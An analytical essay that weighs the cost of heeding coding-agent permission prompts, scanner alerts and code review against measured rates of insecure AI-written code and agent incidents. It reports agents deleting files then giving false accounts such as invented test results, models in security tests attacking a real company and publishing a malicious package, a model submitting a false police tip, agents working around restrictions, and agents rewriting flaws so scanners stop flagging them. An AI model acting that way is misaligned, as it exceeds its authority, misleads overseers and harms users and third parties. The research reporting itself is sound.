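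METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than its estimates, since the missing developers and tasks are the ones likely to benefit most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tests how much this could matter by giving more weight to the developers and tasks that gained most. Even with assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, it estimates a speed-up of only about 20%.

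He and colleagues found a larger gain. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI users produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests. The company's overall figure was 2.09 times, but the rest of the increase reached everyone at once, so they could not tell how much of it AI had caused. Developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, the company put no limit on its AI spending, and a count of pull requests does not measure their value. Gains were 44% in newer projects and 12% in older ones, where the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. That may help explain METR's first result, because its developers were working on mature projects.

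Some companies may gain much more. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR (2026) inferred from this that the total output of Anthropic's researchers had more than doubled. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied how much of the extra code written with AI tools reaches users. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. After developers adopted the full range of AI tools, they recorded 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that people install. In four app stores, the number of new apps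 grew but their total use did not. The study mostly covers public code, so it provides little evidence about companies' internal software, and it measures quality only indirectly. Matching also cannot rule out that people adopt AI tools just as they are about to get busier, although the researchers found no such pattern before adoption.

### What a minute of checking is worth

If AI lets a developer do 1.5 times as much in an hour, then eight minutes of prompts displace about 12 minutes' worth of work at the old pace, and a larger gain displaces more. But the time spent repairing damage also becomes more valuable. If an agent deletes a folder and the developer loses 10 hours, the gain from AI multiplies both c and H, so the break-even probability stays the same. If the loss is instead a fixed sum of money, such as a cloud bill, a 1.5-fold gain would raise a threshold of one in 3,600 to one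 in 2,400.

The small rise in releases suggests that checking may reduce output less than the minutes spent on it would imply. Demirer and colleagues explain the small rise by saying that people still have to review and release what AI writes, and that extra code is a poor substitute for their effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. For example, if code and human effort start out equally important in one stage of production, doubling the code alone raises that stage's output by only 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by 26%.

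In the same example, if the amount of code has doubled and permission prompts slow the agent so that it delivers 5% less, output falls by 0.6%. If checking instead takes 5% of human effort away from reviewing and releasing, output falls by about 4.5%. A prompt therefore reduces output much more when it takes the attention of someone the rest of the work depends on than when it only keeps an agent waiting. Careful code review reduces output for the same reason, so skipping it is an easy way to ship more.

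Heeding a warning may also affect the developer and the employer differently. The company that He and colleagues studied measured progress by merged pull requests per engineer. A reviewer who spends half an hour reading a colleague's change closely adds nothing to their own count, even if the review saves the company a week of repairs.

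## How often generated code is insecure, and what checking it catches

Whether a check is worth half an hour of a reviewer's time depends on how likely generated code is to contain a vulnerability that an attacker would exploit (p), what share of these vulnerabilities the check catches (d) and how much harm a missed one does (H). Researchers mostly measure how often generated code contains a vulnerability, not how often attackers exploit it, so their rates are upper limits on p.

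### Test tasks

Early studies disagreed about whether AI made code less secure. In a 2022 experiment by Perry and colleagues, programmers with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant ran on an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Schneier on Security's *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure* reprints the study's abstract. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) discusses that result alongside two others. Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference between programmers with and without an assistant, and Asare and colleagues found that models did about as well as human programmers.

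Newer models still often fail security tests. Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, has tested more than 100 models, which wrote secure code in 56% of tasks on average (Constantin, 2026, *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*). The average was 55% a year earlier (Trent, 2026, *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest in the summer round, at 68%, while six of the eleven models scored between 50% and 53%. Claude and GPT-6 led the newest round, in October, but Fadilpašić (2026) describes the progress as slow in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*.

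Veracode has a commercial interest in a high failure rate, but academic tests give similar numbers. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on the kind of requests hurried developers make, such as "implement a login API" with no mention of protecting passwords. Every model wrote vulnerable code more than 56% of the time. Vague requests led to vulnerable code most often, at 66%. Requests that openly conflicted with good practice, such as switching off certificate checks, led to it 52% of the time, perhaps because the conflict made the models more careful.

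Lunghi, Djire and colleagues tested three models on three sets of Python tasks in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (November 2026). Of the working programs written by the strongest model, the recent DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, between 41% and 62% were insecure, depending on the set. On the set with the lowest rate, the researchers ran each program as a live server and attacked it, so "insecure" there means an attack succeeded.

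These rates overstate how often everyday code is insecure, because researchers pick tasks that are easy to solve insecurely. One of the three sets included only tasks where a scanner had flagged a model's solution. Much of a developer's work, such as changing the layout of a page, isn't prone to these security mistakes.

Experts disagree about what counts as insecure. Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, to judge the same 50 programs. One called 30 of them secure and the other called 17 secure, so the failure rate was 40% or 66%, depending on the engineer.

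### Code in real projects

Rates in real work are much lower. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes an analysis of 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code that GPT models wrote in real conversations with developers. Scanners and manual inspection found 56 vulnerabilities, about one for every 41 pieces. Many of the pieces were probably too short to contain a serious flaw, and developers may have rewritten them before use.

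Comparing agents with people in the same projects gives a better idea of whether AI changes the risk. Two studies have done this, with opposite results. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) used a program to search the lines added in 8,933 pull requests to popular public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. The program looked for patterns that suggest one of eight weaknesses, such as a password written into the code. It found at least one such pattern in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the humans'. Claude Code was the exception among the five agents, at 9.5%, but its typical pull request was at least five times as long as anyone else's, which gave the program more lines to match. Per line, the differences between agents and humans were negligible.

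Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed 182 public projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They ran Semgrep, a scanner that looks for known bad patterns, on the changed files before and after every commit. Commits by agents added 1.14 times as many security findings per line of source code as commits by humans, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the humans' lines. For security fixes alone, the difference could have been due to chance.

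Neither study found a large overall gap between agent and human code, although Kraishan counted pull requests with at least one match, and Xia and Miller counted findings per line, in a later period and with a different set of rules. Both comparisons are also hard to interpret because developers choose which tasks to give an agent, and because some of the "human" commits surely contain code pasted from a chatbot, which would hide part of any difference.

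If agents and humans write roughly equally risky lines, the number of lines matters more than who wrote them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each developer changed about three times as many lines per day, and human reviewers looked at a smaller share of the changes. At a constant rate of flaws per line, the number of flaws would also roughly triple.

### Counting published vulnerabilities

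The *Vibe Security Radar*, run by Georgia Tech's security laboratory SSLab, counts vulnerabilities that AI-written code has introduced into released software. For each public security advisory, it looks for the commit that fixed the flaw and traces the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced them. If that earlier commit carries an AI tool's signature, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, the project uses a language model to check whether the change caused the vulnerability.

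Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that by March 2026 the project had confirmed 74 cases among more than 43,000 advisories, including 14 critical and 25 high-severity vulnerabilities. The dashboard later listed 78 cases among 46,831 advisories for the period up to 24 March 2026.

The count misses any AI-written code without a signature. Claude Code signs its commits by default, but Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace, so Claude Code's first place in the list is weak evidence of its quality. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the project's founder, Hanqing Zhao, estimated that the true number was five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. He gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source project that relies heavily on AI-written code and had more than 300 advisories. Most of the signatures had been removed,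 so the radar could confirm only about 20 cases.

A count like this gives no rate, because it leaves out how much AI-written code there was. Zhao told The Register, in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, that it was a lower bound and not a ratio. Treating it as a ratio would make AI-written code look more than 20 times as safe as the rest, because the 78 cases are 0.17% of the 46,831 advisories, while Zhao put Claude Code's share of public commits on GitHub at over 4% in early 2026. But the radar can only trace advisories that come with a fix, and only 24% did. The 78 cases are 0.7% of those roughly 11,200 advisories, and if the true count is five to ten times higher, the share is between 3.5% and 7%, which removes the apparent advantage. Many of the advisories also concern code that people wrote before coding agents existed, which lowers AI's share further.

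Commits by AI coding agents are also hard to count. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that searching for only one kind of signature can undercount Claude Code's commits by a factor of 30.

The monthly figures have the same weakness. The radar found about 18 cases in seven months of 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026, 35 of them in March. Developers used agents far more in 2026, so the number would have risen even if the code had improved. The list does show that flaws in AI-written code get past whatever checks a project has, and it shows what kinds they are. They include command injection, where an attacker's input runs as a command, and ways around a login.

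### What review catches

The best recent measurement of d is for AI reviewers. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 real changes that had each introduced a vulnerability into one of nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. They gave eight models each change, its description and the project's code, but no hint about the flaw. They counted a model as catching the vulnerability only if it explained the actual cause.

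The eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. Four of them, Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, found about three-quarters each. Opus 5.5 took 1.4 minutes and cost $0.44 per change, while Grok took 12.6 minutes, cost $3.20 and was statistically no better. All eight models missed the same 23 vulnerabilities.

The projects had merged every one of these changes, so any human review they had did not stop the flaws. A good AI reviewer can therefore catch flaws that remain after human review. The collection doesn't measure how well human reviewers do, because it leaves out any flaw they caught before the merge.

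A d of three-quarters is probably too high for everyday use. A developer has to recognise the right finding among the others, and the leading models put it first in only about half of all cases. In 68% of the misses, a model pointed to a file that contained the flaw but explained it wrongly, so a developer who followed the explanation might fix the wrong thing. Every change in the test also contained a vulnerability, so the experiment does not measure how often a reviewer would raise false alarms on ordinary changes. After the researchers repaired the code, most of the models reported fewer findings, but they still reported some.

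Averaged over the models, AI reviewers found nearly three in four memory errors and only about half of the logic errors, in which the code does what it appears to do but implements the wrong rule. They found about seven in ten flaws contained in a single file, but fewer than four in ten of those spread over five or more.

Evidence on human review is weaker. If a reviewer approves a change without reading it, d is zero. Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed more later maintenance, relative to human code, in projects that merged more pull requests without review, with an increase of about 6% for each additional 10 percentage points. This is a correlation, it covers maintenance of every kind, and the project characteristics they tested explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, in *Insecure by design?*, cite interviews in which developers were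 confident that they could catch security flaws in AI output but did worse than they expected.

### Asking the model for secure code

Few people seem to tell models to write secure code, though doing so takes a few seconds, or no extra time per task if the instruction is in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session. Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WildCode Revisited*, examined real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, 82,843 of which contained code, and found that users seldom asked about security.

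Ma and colleagues ran every request a second time with security guidance added. The vulnerability rate fell by 37% for a small Qwen model, which improved least, and by 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. About a third of the test programs were still vulnerable. The wording seems to matter. In the paper's example, the plain request already asks for secure code, and the improved one adds a list of specific dangers, such as command injection.

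The guidance sometimes backfired. When the request itself conflicted with good practice, adding the guidance turned up to 19% of the outputs from secure to vulnerable, and the net gain was only 12 percentage points. The guidance therefore doesn't replace checking, but it takes so little effort to add that it seems worth including in almost every case.

In tests by Lunghi and colleagues, asking DeepSeek to criticise and revise its own programs raised the share that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 63.5% on one task set. The same step lowered a weaker model's share from 34.7% to 25.6%, mostly because the revisions broke working programs.

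### What scanners catch

Lunghi and colleagues also measured how well two common scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, pick out insecure code. Both look for suspicious patterns in a program's text without running it. The table gives the results for DeepSeek's working programs.

| Task set | Programs that were insecure | Programs flagged | Insecure programs that were flagged | Flagged programs that were insecure |
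|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus (judged by security tests) | 62% | 4% | 4% | 75% |
| BaxBench (judged by live attacks) | 41% | 34% | 32% | 39% |
| RiskyPy (judged by a language model) | 46% | 90% | 94% | 48% |

On SecEvalPlus, the scanners missed almost all the insecure programs. On RiskyPy, they caught nearly all the insecure programs, but only by flagging nine programs in ten. For one model, just over half of the flagged programs were safe, and for the other two, about 40% were. The BaxBench result is the most damaging, because flagged programs were no more likely to be open to attack than unflagged ones.

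An alert that is wrong half the time can still be useful. Herley thought almost every certificate warning was a false alarm, and an alert that is right half the time is excellent by comparison. But on these tests, code without alerts was nearly as likely to be insecure, so an alert mainly helps by showing the developer which line to check. In ordinary projects, where much less of the code is insecure, the share of false alarms would probably be higher.

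The researchers then passed the alerts to the models while the models were writing code. This helped most where one line could be swapped for a safer one, such as a different tool for reading XML files. It failed badly where the alert conflicted with the task. BaxBench programs have to accept connections from other machines, and one Semgrep rule flags that as a problem. Although the models were prompted to put the task first, they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, so other machines could not reach the servers.

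On RiskyPy, passing alerts to the models significantly raised the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but the share of programs that were actually secure rose significantly in only two. An agent told to clear every alert may therefore rewrite a flaw into a form that the scanner no longer detects, and a developer who sees the clean report has less reason to look for it.

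These results cover only Python tasks and two pattern-matching scanners, and scanners that follow data through a whole program may do better. The results also weaken the comparisons between agents and humans, because Kraishan counted suspicious patterns without confirming that anyone could exploit them, as did Xia and Miller.

### Which warnings about code deserve attention

Reading every change closely for security alone is hard to justify. Suppose a careful read takes 10 minutes per 35 lines, or about 17 minutes for a typical 61-line change, and catches half of the flaws. If a missed flaw leads to 10 hours of lost time, the read saves time only when the chance of such a flaw is above about one in 17. Kraishan found even a suspicious pattern in only about one agent pull request in 34, and few such patterns are likely to end in a loss. Review also catches ordinary bugs, which may be reason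 enough to do it. If an AI reviewer finds three-quarters of the flaws and a developer needs five minutes to go through its report, the threshold falls to about one in 90.

The result depends on H. If the same change controls who can log in to a live service, and a breach would take up 1,000 hours, the 17-minute read saves time on average once the chance of a breach exceeds about 1 in 1,700. Nobody has good figures for H in generated code, but severity scores give a rough ranking. Morkonda and colleagues list scores out of 10 based on published vulnerabilities of each type. Missing authentication and passwords written into code both score 9.8, command injection 8.9, and injecting hostile scripts into web pages 6.1. The scores describe how bad an attack could be, but a flaw in a script that only its author runs may do no harm.

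Warnings about authentication, the checks on who a user is, are the most clearly justified. The potential loss is large, and automated checks are weakest here. A scanner that looks for bad patterns cannot detect a missing check, and AI reviewers miss about half of the logic errors. Human attention therefore adds the most in this area. Zhao has seen agents build whole features without any authentication. He advises developers to review AI output "the way you'd review a junior developer's pull request", especially around authentication and input handling.

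Warnings about input handling, which is whatever the program does with text or files from outside, are usually justified too if strangers can reach the program. Zhao's argument about scale applies to both kinds of flaw. Millions of developers use the same few models, so the same mistake can appear in thousands of projects. An attacker who finds it once can search for the rest, which makes each one more likely to be exploited.

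Warnings about secrets in the code, such as a password or cloud key, are worth heeding because a developer can usually tell in seconds whether the string is a real key or a placeholder. That makes c tiny, and therefore the break-even probability too. Such secrets are not especially common in agents' work. In Kraishan's sample, 0.9% of the agents' pull requests had a match, compared with 2.2% of the humans'.

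Other code warnings are usually noise. An alert about something the task requires, such as the open connections in BaxBench, is worth checking once and then silencing with a rule. Alerts on a script that no outsider can reach rarely matter, unless the script later becomes part of a product. The general notice that AI-generated code may be insecure is true, but it appears with every piece of generated code, so it doesn't help a developer decide which changes to read.

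## How often coding agents do damage or are turned against their users

A reviewer can usually read generated code before it does any harm, but an action in a permission prompt takes effect as soon as the developer approves it. For these prompts, p is the chance that the action would do harm and H is the loss if it did. The harm may come from an agent that exceeds its task, or from an attacker who reaches the developer through a package, an editor extension or text that the agent reads. These two sources need separate estimates because an attacker can make a harmful action look routine, while an agent usually doesn't disguise its mistakes.

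### Agents that exceed their task

The best evidence on damage to files is in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Researchers from two American universities and Microsoft collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, most of them from bug trackers on GitHub. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. An agent had done confirmed harm in 158 of the reports. Another 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm.

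Of the 207 reports of harm or working attacks, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords and keys. One user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code. Another agent tried to delete a file named "~", which is also shorthand for the user's home directory, and erased the home directory instead. In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project, where the project's version history can't restore lost files. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account, for instance by inventing test results.

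The researchers traced 105 of the 290 reports partly to the way users handled approvals. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action (a few reports had both problems). One user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

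Careful reading could therefore have prevented the harm in at most about 80 reports, or 28%, and probably in fewer, since some of the prompts those users skipped would also have been uninformative. In the remaining 185 reports, the researchers did not count the user's approval as a cause. Often the agent's safeguards failed when the user had nothing to decide. In 77 reports, for example, a rule covered the agent's built-in tools but not the terminal commands that do the same things.

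Telling the agent what not to do was also unreliable. In 56 reports, the model failed to follow a user's instruction. In 28 of those, the instruction was no longer in the model's input because the program had shortened a long session to make room.

### Four incidents

Anthropic has described in some detail several incidents involving its own models. Four of them show how much losses vary and which warnings might have helped.

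The most ordinary case comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws on the company's internal log of agents' misbehaviour. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work within a project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic doesn't say how many branches or people were affected. Colleagues often have copies of such branches, so restoring them may have taken only an hour or two. A permission prompt would have shown the deletion command, and a user who read it would have had a good chance of spotting the mistake. The same log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to change the structure of a live database,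 where a mistake could do far more damage.

Two worse incidents happened during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They had also said that there was no internet access, but a setup error had left it open. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real, assumed that the exercise covered it, and attacked it in four runs, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Nobody was there to answer a permission prompt, and one naming the company might not have helped, because a tester would have expected to see that name.

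In the other test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. OWASP advises checking a package's age, download count and maintainer before installing it, and a package from a brand-new account would have failed that check. Some of the 15 systems may have been automatic programs that install new packages to examine them, in which case no human could have followed the advice.

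Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer analysis, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards whatever let them continue the task, but it found no sign of goals beyond it. METR has agreed to investigate independently. The revision is a reason to treat any company's first account of an incident as provisional.

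The fourth incident did almost no damage. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions forbade logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved killing and sent the police an invented tip.

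The website's records listed the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later, and called the delay "unacceptable". A permission prompt before the form went out would very likely have stopped the tip, because anyone reading the message could see that the model had witnessed nothing. People spent a few hours on the matter, including staff at a police department that had no part in the test.

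The same report covers models that exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the report describes most cases as forms of "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Developers have seen the same behaviour on a smaller scale when an agent tried another route after they refused its request. Refusing one prompt may therefore not prevent the harm, which lowers d. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal tests until it trusts its monitoring.

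 Other companies' agents have misbehaved too. Fortune notes that OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September.

### Attackers who use the agent

Prompt injection played a part in only 21 of the 290 file reports, against 130 in which the model simply chose a wrong action. The real share is probably higher, because people notice deletions but often miss thefts, and so don't report them. Among the reports that showed whether the user knew about the harm, the user noticed at once in 83%, later in 10% and never in 8%. Security researchers reported the unnoticed cases, which typically involved an agent sending credentials to someone else.

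Reading the approval prompt also helps less against an attacker than against an agent's mistake. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a malicious package's script runs during an ordinary build. The prompt looks the same as it would for a harmless package, so reading it gives the developer almost no help in spotting the attack. A developer has a better chance of catching the problem earlier, when the package first enters the project.

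Herley observed that most phishing sites avoided certificate warnings by having no certificate at all. Attackers on coding agents have likewise found ways to do harm through commands that a tool runs without asking the user. An agent's own mistakes are different because they aren't designed to avoid the approval prompt.

Permission prompts have a better record than certificate errors, for which Herley could not find a single user saved from harm. To test its automatic checker, Anthropic collected 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' real sessions. Some were included because an employee had refused the action, so people sometimes stop real harm by reading a prompt. But the 52 cases don't show how many prompts those employees had to answer to catch the ones they refused.

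### The missing base rate

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of harm per session or per developer. The closest figures come from Anthropic's monitoring of its own models. The company's checker blocked 0.4% of actions when run on 10,000 real ones by employees' agents. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, gives upper limits on the rates of two kinds of misbehaviour per model response. The search for break-ins during tests produced three more figures.

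| Cases | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 actions that the checker blocked | 10,000 actions by employees' agents | 1 in 250 |
| Getting round a restriction | All monitored completions | Under 1 in 10,000 |
| Transferring data without authorisation | All monitored completions | Under 1 in 500,000 |
| 3 break-ins | 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | 1 in 47,000 |
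| 4 break-ins | 9.2 million records with signs of internet access | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 4 break-ins | 481 million records of all kinds | 1 in 120 million |

The last three rows concern nearly the same events, but their rates differ by a factor of about 2,500 because Anthropic searched a larger set of records each time. None of these rates measures a developer's risk, because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

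The first row is closer to everyday work, but it gives only a very loose upper bound. Anthropic counted the 40 blocked actions as false alarms. Even if all of them had been dangerous, and the checker had missed another 17%, as it did in the collection of 52, the rate would be about 1 in 200.

The limits in *Reckless Agentic Behavior* are more useful. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a five-second check that catches half of the harmful actions saves time on average only when the loss from a harmful action exceeds about 28 hours. If 1 in 500,000 is harmful, the loss has to exceed about 1,400 hours. But agents don't ask about most of their actions, and the harmful ones are probably concentrated among those they do ask about. If one action in ten raises a prompt and all the harmful ones are among them, the thresholds fall to about 3 hours and 140 hours. A leaked key to a company's customer database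 could easily cause a loss of 140 hours, while a leaked key to an empty test account would not.

The first limit may be too high because getting round a restriction often does no harm, but both limits may be too low because an automatic monitor can miss things. Both are also based on one company's models.

Lists of incidents cannot show how often coding agents do damage. The 290 file reports include 28 about Copilot, whose users ran 13.5 million sessions in a single week, according to records that Liu and colleagues examined. Even if all 28 incidents had happened in that week, that would be one report for every 480,000 sessions, but hardly anyone who loses an afternoon's work reports it publicly. Claude Code has 97 reports, which may mean that it does more damage, has more users who run it unsupervised, or has more users who file bug reports on GitHub. Lists also leave out cases in which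 someone read the prompt and refused, so they cannot show how often prompts work.

### Rare, very large losses

The file reports give some idea of H. Where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered, 31% of cases were easy to put right, 29% took substantial effort, 17% ended in partial loss and 23% in total loss. Suppose users lost half an hour, 8 hours, 20 hours and 100 hours respectively. The average is then about 29 hours, with total losses making up 80% of it. If a total loss is 1,000 hours, the average rises to about 236 hours. That one change in the guess about the worst cases lowers the break-even probability for a five-second check that catches half of the harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 85,000. People are more likely to report a disaster than a nuisance, so the true shares of partial and total loss are probably smaller.

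It would be hard to estimate the average loss precisely, even with a large survey. If one developer in 1,000 lost 1,000 hours a year to an agent and the others lost nothing, the average loss would be an hour a year, or 15 seconds per working day. That would justify reading at most three prompts a day. A survey of 5,000 developers would find five victims on average, but it could easily find two or nine by chance, so its estimate of the average loss could vary more than fourfold.

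Personal experience is an even worse guide. A team of 20 has a 98% chance of going a year without such a loss. Its members would reasonably conclude that the prompts are useless, just as they would if the risk were zero.

A clean record more easily justifies skipping checks when the possible loss is small. By a statistical rule of thumb, after n harmless trials, the true rate of harm is probably below 3 ÷ n. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day for a year of 240 working days without any harm can be fairly confident that p is below 1 in 8,000. For a loss of 10 hours, the same five-second check is worthwhile only if p is above 1 in 3,600, so the developer has good grounds to skip it. For a loss of 1,000 hours, the threshold is 1 in 360,000. Showing that p is below this threshold would take more than a million harmless prompts, or about 45 years of work.

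### Whether the risk is rising

For accidents, the chance of harm per action seems to be falling, though unevenly. In tests where researchers wrote the start of the model's response, Claude Mythos Preview acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for the older Opus 4.6. In a rebuilt version of the test in which Mythos 5 had published its package, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. These tests push models towards bad behaviour, so the rates are useful to developers only for comparing models. Developers also give agents more to do each year. If the harm per action halves while the number of actions doubles, each developer suffers as much harm as before, but each prompt is less worth reading.

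Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) changed its assessment of cyberattacks within a few weeks. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that cyberattacks had not risen comparably. Officials were still saying much the same about exploitation on 3 November (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

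*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes automated attempts on organisations' internet-facing services, some of which caused downtime or gave attackers a foothold. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave no count, so it is hard to say how large the rise is, or whether more attacks are succeeding or attackers are only trying more often. The NCSC said that the attackers were using no new weaknesses, that their tools were easy to detect, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

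This raises p for warnings about exposed keys and unprotected services but hardly changes it for a typical permission prompt, because none of this is evidence that more attackers are reaching developers through their coding agents. The NCSC says attackers can now find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. Over the summer, models from four companies reached real systems during security tests, and Martin reports that most got in by basic means, including exposed credentials.

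The effect on scanner alerts is harder to judge. The NCSC's chief said that the project behind Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. More published fixes mean more alerts for developers to work through, and attackers can exploit an unfixed flaw sooner. Both c and p go up, and no figures show which goes up faster.

The NCSC's newest assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), dated 1 December, says that progress in AI models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A developer who has left a key in a public project for years without trouble did so when people did most of the searching, so that experience is a poor guide to the next year.

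## Who pays when a warning is ignored

If a developer ignores a scanner's alert about a key left in a public project and an attacker finds the key, the developer may lose an afternoon replacing it. The employer pays the cloud bill that the attacker runs up, and customers whose records the key unlocked may have to deal with fraud for years. The developer therefore bears only part of the loss. In the rule for a single warning (heeding it is worthwhile if c < p × d × H × s), s is the developer's share.

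The users in Herley's paper bore little of the loss either, because their banks refunded them. But a bank that pays for thefts can also prevent some, for example by blocking a suspicious transfer, whereas customers whose records leak through a careless developer's code usually don't know that anyone received a warning.

### How the answer depends on s

Suppose an agent has rewritten the login code of a live service, and a developer needs 17 minutes to read the change closely. Suppose also that one such change in 500 contains a flaw that leads to a breach, that a close read catches half of these flaws, and that a breach takes 1,000 hours in total from the people it affects. On average, the read then saves one hour (1/500 × 1/2 × 1,000). How much of that hour the developer saves depends on s, the share of the lost hours that falls on the developer.

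| Developer's share of the loss (s) | Average time the read saves the developer | Result for the developer of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 minutes | Gains 43 minutes |
| 50% | 30 minutes | Gains 13 minutes |
| 28% | 17 minutes | Breaks even |
| 5% | 3 minutes | Loses 14 minutes |
| 0% | None | Loses 17 minutes |

An employee who would do 50 of the 1,000 hours of clearing up has an s of 5%. Skipping the read leaves that employee 14 minutes ahead but leaves everyone together, including the employee, 43 minutes behind. The read is therefore worth doing overall, though not for the person who has to do it, whereas the phishing advice Herley examined was not worth following even with everybody's losses counted.

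The table assumes that developers care only about their own time. Most people would also mind causing strangers a loss, and that concern has the same effect as a larger s, so the rule probably overestimates neglect.

### A private prototype

A hobbyist who builds a private prototype bears nearly all of the loss, so s is close to 1. If the agent deletes the project, the hobbyist loses a weekend's work, and nobody else has grounds to complain about the skipped prompts. If the same laptop holds an employer's passwords, a stolen password raises H, and it lowers s because most of the extra loss falls on the employer.

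The developer's share of the loss, s, also changes when other people start using the prototype. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, describes building work tools with Claude Code and preparing a test version of RockerMail, the first of these apps that other people will use. The agent's prompts look the same before and after such a launch, so a developer who learned to skip checks while s was 1 has to notice the change without help.

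### An employee with an output target

When an employee ignores a warning, the employer and its customers usually bear most of the damage. The employee may have an unpleasant week or even lose their job if the mistake is serious.

The employer also pays for the 17 minutes, so an employee with no target to meet gives up little by reading. At the company that He and colleagues studied, engineers had to double their merged pull requests, so the 17 minutes came out of the time they had to meet that target. With an s of 5%, reading saves the employee three minutes, so it is in their interest only if they feel the loss of fewer than three of the 17 minutes. An employee with a demanding target will feel the loss of most of them.

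An employer that wants employees to do the read can have them bear more of the loss or less of the effort. Raising the employee's share of the loss, s, to 28% would mean a penalty of 280 hours, or 35 working days, after a breach. Most people who skipped the same read would never have a breach and so would never be penalized, and anyone who expected such a penalty would have a good reason to hide a mistake.

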